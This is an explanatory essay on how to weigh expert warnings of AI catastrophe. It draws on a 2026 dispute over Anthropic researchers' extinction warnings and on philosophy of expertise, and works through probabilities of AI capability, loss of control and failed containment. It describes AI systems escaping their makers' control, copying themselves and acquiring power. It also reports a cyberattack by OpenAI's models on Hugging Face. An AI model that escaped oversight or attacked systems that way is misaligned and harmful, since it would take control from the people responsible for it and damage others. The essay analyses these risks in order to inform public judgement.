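# Expert warnings of AI catastrophe and the charge of naivety: how to judge people who speak outside their field

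## What the warnings say and how they are dismissed

For more than a decade, physicists, computer scientists and founders of AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. Several of them helped to build the systems they warn about. Critics dispute both the danger and the speakers' competence, saying that the computer scientist knows nothing of armies or diplomacy, or that the famous physicist knows nothing of computer science. Most listeners cannot check either side's claims themselves and have to decide how far to rely on the speakers, so a charge of naivety matters a great deal if it is justified.

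### The exchange of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent about three years in AI research at Anthropic and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). He wrote that both companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything and designs its own successors. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives choose sober words for the press and express fear in private.

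Strictly speaking, Coxon reported a belief, and two colleagues confirmed that night that they held it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger also called the current risk "low", according to Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI 'could kill us all'* (2026). He was worried about systems that improve themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable models, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

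Support came from outside the company too. Paul Christiano wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

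The first prominent official to answer was Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Defense Department, which was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reported his remarks to a defence industry conference on September 10. Michael said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He attributed the reaction to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and said such fears had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". His substantive claim was that the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with the government could mitigate the harms.

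Two days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and President Trump aimed his reply at him and other executives more than at Coxon. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, reported Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said "the only one that is happy about it is China". According to Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, he also argued that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies, and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

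Vice President JD Vance objected to the companies' motives and consistency. In a clip posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026), he said it was "a little bit weird" that so many AI firms were "begging the government to regulate them", and that it felt like "a bit of a trojan horse". He also told the companies not to build a "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation, according to Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that he still asked Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China.

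Michael, Trump and Vance did not call any researcher ignorant of AI or war in these remarks. Trump's point about China concerns the disadvantage of slowing down, which would be the same whoever proposed it. Michael's "fear of change" is a guess at why people find the warning persuasive. His assertion that existing institutions can cope comes closest to a charge of naivety, since it contradicts Coxon on how institutions will behave. But Michael gave no reason why Coxon would be a poor judge of that.

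### What "technologically naive" can mean

The charge of naivety can mean two things, and people switch between them. One is that the speaker is naive about the technology. Critics said this of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk when they warned about AI in the 2010s, because neither had done research in the field. The other is that the speaker understands the technology very well but is naive in expecting it, on its own, to determine what armies, states and institutions do.

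Nobody can plausibly accuse Geoffrey Hinton of not understanding AI, since he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI. It is hard to accuse Amodei of that either. A critic can still call either of them naive about politics. Coxon made the kind of claim at issue when he predicted in his posts that superhuman systems will "acquire real power and resources". Computer scientists and security engineers can judge how well a system can hack, but whether hacking leads to power also depends on what banks, police forces and generals do once they notice. Peter Sandman (2017), a consultant on risk communication, argued more generally in a column on expert disagreement that technical experts often claim special credibility on values and policy, and that they don't deserve it.

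It helps to know which charge a critic is making, because evidence that someone understands AI doesn't answer the charge that they are naive about international politics, and vice versa. Hinton's publications show that he understands neural networks, but not whether he understands deterrence. Musk has sold rockets to governments for two decades, which may have taught him something about how states behave but not about how a model learns.

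Self-interest is a separate charge. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the firms they bind. Vance had already suggested in Paris that February that companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Coxon anticipated the suspicion and told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. The accusation of self-interest is hard to reconcile with the charge of political naivety, because a naive person is sincere and mistaken, whereas Sacks credits Anthropic with considerable political skill when he calls its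 strategy "sophisticated". A critic who wants to press both charges against Amodei needs to explain how they fit together.

Other critics address the warnings rather than the people giving them. Axios thought it reckless to ignore the insiders but called their warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon does not say what anyone should do about the danger. That is a fair complaint about a policy proposal, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk. The security experts in Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, think the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent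 enough to value it, and that people would have other powerful AIs on their side if it did not value humanity. That argument may be weak, since intelligence and benevolence do not obviously go together, but it addresses the danger, and its merit does not depend on who makes it.

### When a speaker's competence matters

Philosophers call an assertion testimony when a listener takes it as evidence and cannot check it directly. Coxon's central sentence involves testimony at two levels, because a reader has to trust Coxon about what his colleagues believe and then trust the colleagues about AI. With his trojan horse comparison, Vance mainly doubts that the companies mean what they say. Someone who calls them naive accepts that they mean it but denies that they are in a position to know.

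The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) uses an example to show why it matters so much whether a speaker is in a position to know. A listener relaxes in a parked car with eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but then looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road. Philosophers disagree about where the original reason came from. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that a bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to accept it, even with no information about the speaker, while Goldman suspects that children learn from experience that people mostly talk about things they can see. On either view, the listener no longer has that reason after seeing the blindfold.

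Attacking a speaker's competence is therefore fair whenever the listener was relying on the speaker's word. Hubinger's post, for example, gives a figure of 10% without deriving it, so anyone who accepts the figure is trusting Hubinger and can fairly ask what in his work qualifies him to estimate it.

The same attack on a speaker's expertise becomes a fallacy when the critic takes it as evidence that the speaker's claim is false. If a blindfolded man says that a passing car is red, the blindfold is a reason to discount his word, but not a reason to think the car is some other colour. Someone who concludes that AI is safe because Musk is not an AI researcher makes this mistake. Musk's lack of expertise only means that his word should persuade a listener less.

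It is also a fallacy to answer an argument by describing the person who made it. Boak reports that Amodei's case for slowing down cited a cyberattack in July 2026 by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. That attack is a public event, and whether it happened does not depend on how well Amodei understands diplomacy. The same applies to critics. Franzen says openly that he is a journalist and not an AI researcher. That is a reason to take little comfort from the mere fact that he is unworried, but his argument still needs an answer.

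### Choosing between experts

Competence is easy to judge when one speaker wears a blindfold. It is much harder when two apparent experts contradict each other and the listener lacks the knowledge to judge their arguments, a predicament that Goldman named the novice/expert problem. One expert can test another against what she already knows. A novice has no opinions in the field firm enough to use that way. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too bleak and listed five sources of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over another:

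1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024) that novices cannot use this evidence reliably in the disputes where they most need it. He accepted that all five are marks of a reliable expert, but argued that judging them correctly requires the expertise that novices lack.

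Goldman concedes that a novice usually cannot tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true or whether they support the conclusion. He hopes the novice can still notice whether one side answers every objection while the other does not, which would be some sign that the first side knows more. But he admits that a polished debater can give the same impression. Levy thinks this admission defeats the test, because a well-prepared advocate will outshine any genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater.

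Agreement looks more promising, because anyone can count heads. Goldman shows with a little probability theory why the count can mislead. Let H be a hypothesis, such as that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. The evidential force of one expert's belief in H is its likelihood ratio: how probable it is that the expert would believe H if H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. When expert Y joins expert X, the ratio for the pair is

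ratio for X alone × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)].

Suppose X's belief is three times as probable if H is true than if it is false, so the ratio for X alone is 3. If Y always copies X, the bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and the ratio for the pair is still 3. The same holds if Y follows X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1. Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if Y is less likely to follow X when X is wrong. If Y follows X 80% of the time when H is true and 40% when it is false, the ratio doubles to 6.

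Coxon, Hubinger and Marks shared an employer when they formed or voiced their views, and Christiano once wrote a paper with that employer's chief executive. Their four views together therefore deserve more weight than one alone, but less than four times as much. Marks's observation about senior staff may reflect the better information that comes with seniority, or a company founded on worries about AI may promote people who share them. Levy questions how much to discount for such ties. Scientists rightly depend on one another all the time, and a biologist takes much of evolutionary theory on trust. Only someone who knows a field well can tell when its members defer too much, and climate sceptics exploit this difficulty by dismissing the scientific consensus as groupthink.

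Credentials are no better a guide in a long-running dispute, because both sides have them. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who publicly backed the doubters of climate science. A novice can't rank the bodies that award the credentials without knowing which of them to trust, which is the same problem as knowing which experts to trust.

To show how interests can bias findings, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Levy does not deny that money biases research, but he points out that each side in a dispute can accuse the other of bias, since scientists too depend on grants and want prestige. He adds that weighing one bias against another is a specialist's job.

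Goldman rates track records as perhaps the best evidence of the five. Few people can now say whether the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it is. A forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right has demonstrated expertise to laypeople. Levy answers that this works for eclipses and car repairs but fails where experts dispute the track record itself, as they still do over the effects of pandemic lockdowns. He writes of disputes that persist, "Were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now."

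Forecasts of extinction are especially hard to score. If one came true, nobody would be left to credit it, and survival would not refute Hubinger's estimate of 10%, which makes survival the more likely outcome. Any track record has to come from nearer-term predictions. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That is one failed prediction by one person, and a fair count would also include the times sceptics said that AI would never do something it now does.

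### How much of Levy's objection to accept

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for passing judgement in a field where one lacks competence, on the strength of competence in another. Levy argues that experts who do this reach unreliable verdicts, and that a novice who uses Goldman's list to decide which expert to believe is doing much the same with even less to go on. In Levy's view, people use credentials and consensus to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities comes to trust the people they employ, and someone who trusts a bad source extends that trust just as conscientiously. Levy would therefore rather improve the information environment, for instance by giving reliable news sources a wider reach, than coach individuals in choosing experts.

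This seems right where accomplished AI researchers disagree about whether future systems will escape control. An outsider should not expect a checklist to reveal who is correct. But Levy's argument is about identifying which expert is right, and people who hear a warning often need less than that. Goldman asks whether a novice can justifiably give somewhat more credence to one expert than to another, and Levy grants that the criteria screen out some bad testimony and that reminders to apply them are sometimes useful. In a footnote, he adds that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about.

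In much of the September exchange, the participants were also addressing different questions. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Michael said that markets, industry and government could mitigate the harms of AI. Both statements could be true, and a careful reader can see that without a doctorate.

Levy's objection also applies to dismissals of the warnings. To decide that somebody has strayed outside their field, a listener must judge where fields begin and end, which Levy thinks novices do badly. He discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Another philosopher had classed Happer as a trespasser, but Levy notes that physics is part of climate science, so being a physicist does not settle whether Happer is outside his field. A listener who dismisses Hinton as a computer scientist talking about war makes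 the same kind of judgement. If novices should distrust their own verdict that a warning is sound, they should equally distrust their verdict that the speaker is naive, so they cannot treat ignoring the warning as a neutral default.

A novice can still find out what a speaker's claim is about, whether earlier dated predictions came true, how well scientists in a similar position did in the past, and who gains from being believed. This is fairly ordinary work, but it can't start until the reader separates the warning into its different claims, because Hubinger may be an authority on one and a novice on the next.

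## Separating the claims in a warning and matching them to fields

For AI to cause the kind of catastrophe that Coxon warned of, someone has to build a system with superhuman abilities, its makers have to lose control of it, governments and armed forces have to fail to stop it, and the damage has to be enormous. A person may be qualified to judge only some of these steps. Amodei's call for slower development includes the further claim that slowing down would help, which takes different knowledge to judge.

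### Five claims and their fields

| Claim | What the speaker asserts | Fields that bear on it | How established they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI will reach a given level of ability by a given date | Machine learning, chip and energy supply, economics of investment | Well established for measuring current systems, much less so for forecasting |
| Control | Such systems will escape their makers' control | AI alignment, computer security, safety engineering | Security is established; alignment is young and has no superhuman system to study |
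| Containment | States and armed forces will fail to stop an escaped system | Military studies, intelligence, cyber defence, international relations | Established, but their cases involve human opponents |
| Harm | The damage will be catastrophic | Depends on the cause: epidemiology, nuclear strategy, infrastructure engineering | Established for particular hazards, barely for human extinction |
| Remedy | A proposed measure would reduce the danger | Law, public policy, arms control, economics, computer engineering | Established, with past treaties and regulations to study |

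A field can be old and respected and still be a poor guide to a new question. *Too humble for words* describes the conditions in which expert judgement tends to be good: wrong predictions fail quickly and clearly, and researchers can isolate causes. Predictions about what AI will be able to do next year come fairly close to these conditions, because anyone can test the new models when they arrive. Predictions about containing AI are much further from them. People have studied war for centuries, but no army has tried to stop an AI system more capable than its officers, so no officer has been able to learn from mistakes in doing so.

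The claims also have to be specific enough to judge. Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10% for the death of all humans, whereas Christiano spoke of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still agree with Christiano. Evidence can also support some claims more than others. The cyberattack on Hugging Face that Amodei cited is evidence about capability and control, but weaker evidence about containment, because a company does not have a state's means of defence.

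Hubinger's single figure covers both control and containment. He works on alignment, so he is an authority on control to the extent that anyone is, but he has no obvious advantage over other well-informed people on containment.

### Ballantyne's account of trespassing

Whether Hubinger oversteps by giving such a figure depends on what counts as overstepping. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) treats a field as a set of questions, which may be much narrower than an academic discipline. An expert has enough relevant evidence to answer those questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret it well. Experts can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, though many of his views were mistaken. Trespassers judge a field in which they lack the evidence, the skill or both.

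One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers found no such benefits, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. The biologist Richard Dawkins writes about religion, and philosophers of religion, including atheists, complain that he attacks straw men. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has called philosophy "useless", apparently without knowing much about it. Philosophers also trespass on other fields. Reviewers of Colin McGinn's book *The Meaning of Disgust* said he had ignored the empirical research, and McGinn replied that his main question was purely philosophical.

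These cases are easy to recognise because the boundary is clear. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is common, and harder to notice, on hybrid (or "hybridized") questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A question can be hybrid even if only one field has taken it up so far. AI containment is a hybrid question even when only AI researchers are discussing it, because the answer depends on both what an escaped system could do and how armies, network operators and governments would respond.

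Ballantyne thinks it can be proper to investigate a question outside one's field, but he objects to holding a confident answer to it. Experts who realise that they are trespassing have a reason to lower their confidence unless they have a good defence, and he considers three possible defences.

Experts who speak outside their field might say the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This argument works against astrology, but researchers dismiss one another's fields too easily, and it usually takes some knowledge of a field to show that it is worthless. Or they might say their own field's evidence already settles the matter, in which case they need to explain why informed people still disagree.

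Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over. An AI researcher might say that anyone who can reason about complex systems can reason about states. Psychologists have studied such transfer for more than a century, and Ballantyne describes an experiment from 1908 that others repeated in 1941. In the later version, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target, which refraction made look displaced. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned about refraction needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. But the second task closely resembled the first. In another study, participants who solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure.

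People can also apply their skills where they don't fit. Researchers gave schoolchildren a set of ordinary mathematical problems and included an unanswerable one, which asked how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that this was the kind of thing one did in such problems. A computer scientist who treats a war as an optimisation problem could be making the same mistake, and so could a general who treats an AI system as another enemy commander.

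*On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty*, a forum post, objects that Ballantyne relies on decades-old studies from psychology, a field known for findings that fail to replicate. Its author thinks that someone with good statistics and a little background knowledge can interpret most social science and some of medicine correctly, but admits they may be overrating those skills. The objection has some force where the trespasser mainly needs to read published studies, but less on containment, where there are no studies of the event itself.

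Even if a skill transfers, the trespasser still lacks the other field's evidence. Ballantyne also wants to see a track record in the new field, much as one would ask to hear some jazz from a classical pianist who claims to play it.

Trespassers rarely notice any of this. Ballantyne attributes this to the Dunning–Kruger effect. People who lack the knowledge to get an answer right also lack the knowledge to recognise a right answer, so they can't see their mistakes. A speaker's confidence about a neighbouring subject is therefore poor evidence of competence in it. This applies both to AI researchers who are sure that governments will fail and to officials who are sure that someone can always switch the machine off.

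Ballantyne suggests a few ways experts can avoid this problem. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when scientists claimed to have discovered that free will is an illusion. Few people make that effort, although some acquire what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to do its work. Experts can also confine their confidence to narrower questions, for example by speaking conditionally. An AI researcher might say that an escaped system will be able to keep copying itself if governments cannot cut it off from computers, and leave others to judge whether governments can do that.

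But Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, and he suggests that they never do it alone. A researcher has better reason to hold an answer if a colleague from the other field says it sounds right. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Christiano all come from AI research, so their agreement doesn't provide this kind of check on their claims about containment.

### What exactly is wrong with it

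Ballantyne's explanation best fits people who know they have trespassed, since that knowledge should lower their confidence. Pauling never admitted to trespassing. Joshua DiPaolo, in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021), argues that a good account must also cover trespassers who do not acknowledge what they are doing, and must involve their expertise. He proposes that experts have an authority that carries responsibilities, and that trespassers abuse this authority through neglect. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, agrees with DiPaolo that an uncle who is an engineer can lecture the family about politics without causing much alarm, because he is not citing his engineering expertise as a reason to believe him.

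If DiPaolo is right, it matters how a speaker gets an audience. If a broadcaster introduces Hinton as a Nobel laureate and then asks him what armies would do, the audience may give his answer more weight than his work on neural networks justifies. The same opinion would do little harm if presented as one citizen's guess.

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that when listeners are likely to mistake an expert's remarks outside her field for expert testimony, she should tell them that she is not speaking as an expert. His examples are a meteorologist who studies the composition of the atmosphere and is asked about marine life on local television, and a psychologist of colour vision who comments on a defendant's troubled social environment while testifying in court. Satta (2022) quotes and criticises the proposal in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*.

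Satta accepts the rule for the television interview but thinks it too weak for a courtroom. Jurors may forget the disclaimer during hours of testimony, and a judge who lets a witness continue implies that the witness is qualified. He describes the case of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face in 1988. A jury convicted Weeks of attempted murder, which required an act that could have killed the guard, although saliva does not transmit HIV. The court had admitted four people as experts on the virus. A psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, neither trained in infectious disease, testified that spitting could transmit it. A specialist in infectious disease called the possibility "low but certainly not zero". The defence's witness, who ran an HIV research programme, said that nobody had ever shown such transmission.

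Satta argues that the judge and jurors could have identified the worst trespassers from information such as their credentials. This is a more hopeful view of novices than Levy's, and it seems right about the psychologist. The infectious disease specialist is a harder case because he was close enough to the subject to sound authoritative but apparently missed something that an HIV specialist knew. Hinton and Hubinger are more like him than like the psychologist. Most AI warnings reach people through posts and interviews, where nobody excludes unqualified testimony, so Gerken's disclaimer would be useful there. It would be just as useful from a defence official who predicts what future AI systems will be unable to do.

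### Neighbouring fields

Watson objects that Ballantyne pictures fields as fenced property, when many overlap. A haematologist in charge of a patient may reject an oncologist's advice to transplant bone marrow because the patient cannot absorb enough nutrition to qualify. The haematologist has crossed into cancer treatment, but responsibly, since both doctors share general medical knowledge and the haematologist is considering the patient's whole condition. In Watson's account, experts have authority in a neighbouring field to the degree that it overlaps with their own. Computer security overlaps with both AI research and military cyber defence, so a security engineer can speak with some authority about how an AI system might spread through networks and how defenders might respond. Neural network research overlaps only slightly with nuclear deterrence, so expertise in one gives little authority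 in the other.

For novices, Watson recommends a "council of trust", a group of experts from several neighbouring fields who are free to disagree. He concedes that these councils help little with new problems. In early 2020 even virologists did not know how SARS-CoV-2 spread or how much masks would help. Containing an escaped AI would also be a new problem, and novices might learn little from a council beyond how much its members disagree.

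Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, also think that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. A listener can look for this. An AI researcher who discusses containment and takes strategists' debates seriously deserves more attention than one who seems unaware of them.

Outsiders sometimes do better than insiders. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) credits trespassers with some of the significant discoveries in the history of science. Watson cites InnoCentive, a company started by the drug maker Eli Lilly. It posted online 21 problems that Lilly's chemists could not solve, and outsiders solved just over a third of them. One solver was a lawyer who specialised in chemical patents. Experts could check those solutions, but nobody can check an outsider's answer about containment in the same way.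 Such successes are therefore a better reason to hear outsiders' arguments than to trust their estimates.

### When the critic is trespassing too

If containment is a hybrid question, a retired general who confidently says that states would cope is also trespassing, because the general lacks evidence about AI just as the AI researcher lacks evidence about armies. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who decided which groups own which questions. Philosophers of religion call Dawkins a trespasser, but Smith doubts that they know more about the divine than clergy do, or more about religion's social effects than sociologists do. Several readers told him that many religious studies scholars regard the philosophers as the trespassers.

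Whether Pauling seems to have overstepped his expertise depends on who is judging. Ballantyne mentions his campaign against atomic weapons without criticism, while Watson lists it next to vitamin C as a cause for which he traded on his expertise. A similar problem arose in the pandemic, when people disputed whether epidemiologists should take precedence over economists. Levy observes that someone who can assess claims about how viruses evolve typically can't weigh the benefits of lockdowns against their harms.

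Some opinions on a hybrid question are still better than others. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, cites the film director James Cameron, who told an interviewer that he had warned everyone about AI in 1984, the year of *The Terminator*. The researcher and the general each have part of the evidence the question requires, and Cameron has neither part. A critic can fairly point out what an AI researcher does not know about armies, but a critic who then answers the question alone, and with confidence, is open to the same complaint.

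Listeners should not respond by doubting everything, either. *Too humble for words* discusses experiments in which people who had become more humble lost confidence in well-founded beliefs as well as shaky ones. It is better to lower confidence one claim at a time. If an AI researcher knows little about diplomacy, that is a reason to discount her view of containment, but not her account of what current models can do.

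### A worked example

Multiplying probabilities shows how much a military objection can change. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody should read them as estimates. Each one is conditional, meaning that it gives the chance of a step if all the earlier steps have happened:

- capability: 0.6
- loss of control, given the capability: 0.3
- failed containment, given loss of control: 0.4
- catastrophic harm, given failed containment: 0.5

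The chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

Suppose a military specialist thinks the warner has underrated armed forces, and cuts the chance of failed containment from 0.4 to 0.1. The product falls fourfold, to 0.9%. That could well change what a government is willing to spend on the problem, but it does not refute the warning, since most people would still take an almost one in a hundred chance of catastrophe seriously. To bring the product below one in a thousand, the specialist would have to put the chance of failed containment at about 1%, which is a very confident answer to a hybrid question.

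Military knowledge can also raise the estimate. Another specialist might know how slowly rival governments share intelligence, or how heavily armed forces depend on civilian networks, and raise the chance of failed containment to 0.8, which makes the product 7.2%. A critic who says that AI researchers do not understand war has given a reason to distrust their figure for containment, but has not said whether it is too high or too low.

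Public warnings rarely come with such a breakdown. Boyd calls conclusions that experts offer without their evidence or reasoning "black-box expertise", and argues that this makes trespassers harder to spot. One of his examples is Christiano's earlier remark that "maybe we're talking about a 50/50 chance of catastrophe" soon after AI reaches human level. That figure assumes the capability already exists. In the illustrative numbers, the remaining three steps multiply to 6%. To reach 50% by the same route, each step would need a probability of about 0.8, and a reader could then ask why Christiano expected governments to fail so often. He may have had other routes in mind, but readers can't tell from a single figure.

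### What the product leaves out

A product like this is only as reliable as the list of steps. The list above has no separate step for someone deciding to use the system, and adding one with a probability below 1 would lower the result. A sceptic can exploit this by dividing a story into ten steps and giving each a generous-looking 80%, which produces a result of 11% even if several of the steps are nearly certain once the others have happened.

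Dependence between the steps causes a subtler error. A specialist asked whether armed forces could stop a rogue AI may picture an average system, but the systems that escape are likely to be more formidable than average. Suppose that half of all capable systems are modest, with a 0.1 chance of escaping and a 0.1 chance of defeating containment, and that the other half are formidable, with chances of 0.5 and 0.7. The averages are 0.3 and 0.4, as in the example. But five out of six escaped systems are formidable, so the chance of failed containment after an escape is 0.6, and the product rises from 3.6% to 5.4%. Dependence can also lower the product, for instance if a minor escape frightened governments into preparing.

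The same harm could also come about by other routes. For example, terrorists might use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen, without anyone losing control of the system. If a second, independent route has a 2% chance, the chance of catastrophe by at least one of the two is 1 − (0.964 × 0.98), or about 5.5%. The first specialist's correction, which cut the risk from the single route to a quarter, would then cut the total to roughly half, or 2.9%.

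### Danger and remedy

None of the four probabilities concerns a remedy. When Trump said that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI, he gave a reason to think that slowing down would have serious drawbacks. He may be right, in which case slowing down alone would be a mistake, but AI systems would be no easier to control and no less harmful. Similarly, cancer was no less dangerous because Pauling was wrong about treating it with vitamin C.

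Suppose an international agreement to slow down would give researchers time to cut the chance of losing control from 0.3 to 0.1. With the illustrative numbers, the danger would fall from 3.6% to 1.2%. If a diplomat shows that no such agreement is possible, the danger stays at 3.6%, so the objection gives no reason to worry less. A critic might also argue that a remedy would do more damage than the danger it is meant to reduce. That is a reason to reject the remedy, but the judgment depends partly on values, and Sandman denies that technical experts have any special standing on those.

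A bad proposal can still count against the person who makes it. Judging whether a treaty would hold takes some of the same knowledge about how states behave as judging whether governments would contain an escaped system. If Amodei misjudges how China would respond to a slowdown, listeners have some reason to discount his views on containment too, but not his claims about capability or control. The AI researchers who signed open letters calling for a ban on autonomous weapons also relied on such judgements about states, since a ban works only if governments agree to it and comply.

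## Testing the objection that founders and scientists do not understand war and diplomacy

The campaign against autonomous weapons is a fair test of the charge of political naivety. In 2015, AI researchers made public claims about both machines and governments. Identifiable critics disputed those claims, and enough has happened since to compare the two sides.

The charge is most serious when critics name particular mistakes. People trained in computing may assume that armies adopt a weapon as soon as engineers can build it. They may imagine an attack on people who don't defend themselves, when real enemies adapt. They may see an arms race as an error that a clear explanation would correct, although each government has its own reasons to fear falling behind. And they may ask for a treaty without working out how inspectors would detect cheating.

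### Who makes the objection

Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the researchers' proposed ban on AI weapons "unrealistic and dangerous". The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute hosted the proposal, disagreed but thanked Wallace for arguing in the open (Tegmark, *Wallace defends AI weapons*, 2015). Robert Marks is harsher in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), where he says that campaigners who made a film about killer drones behaved like "untutored Chicken Littles" and should have asked "seasoned experts with domain expertise". But Marks is a professor of electrical and computer engineering, and in the same article he makes a contested claim outside his own field, that Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme helped to bring down the Soviet Union.

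The expert Marks had in mind was Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the Defense Department working group behind its policy on autonomy in weapons. Scharre's version of the objection is narrower and better. In an extract published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), where he works, he says he and his opponents agree about what is technically feasible. He thinks their disagreements are as much about politics, sociology and how institutions react to technology as about engineering. If that is right, an AI researcher has no special authority on much of the dispute.

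Some critics object more to what the experts emphasise than to their competence. After Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leader of the campaign, gave a BBC lecture on AI in warfare, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus warned about different dangers. University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* lists the militarisation of space and robot wars over resources at the poles or in the deep ocean. Those dangers may be real, but that doesn't show Russell was wrong about the ones he described.

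### The open letters

Researchers released the first letter in July 2015 at a leading AI conference in Buenos Aires. It described autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as armed quadcopters that search for people who meet set criteria. It said that such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that an arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with them. It predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists and warlords, because they need no rare materials. The letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

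Russell (2022) counts 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people among the signatories of the first letter. In 2017 the heads of many robotics and information technology companies, including Elon Musk, signed a second letter, in which they urged the United Nations to resume talks it had suspended for budgetary reasons.

AI research covers the claim about feasibility, but the claims about an arms race and the spread to terrorists depend on how governments, manufacturers and smugglers behave.

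The most thorough early criticism came from inside the technical world. In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University, Catherine Tessier of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and the philosopher Thomas Powers went through the 2015 letter almost line by line. They thought that many of its statements lacked scientific support, and that scientists who speak publicly as a community must be sure their knowledge warrants what they say.

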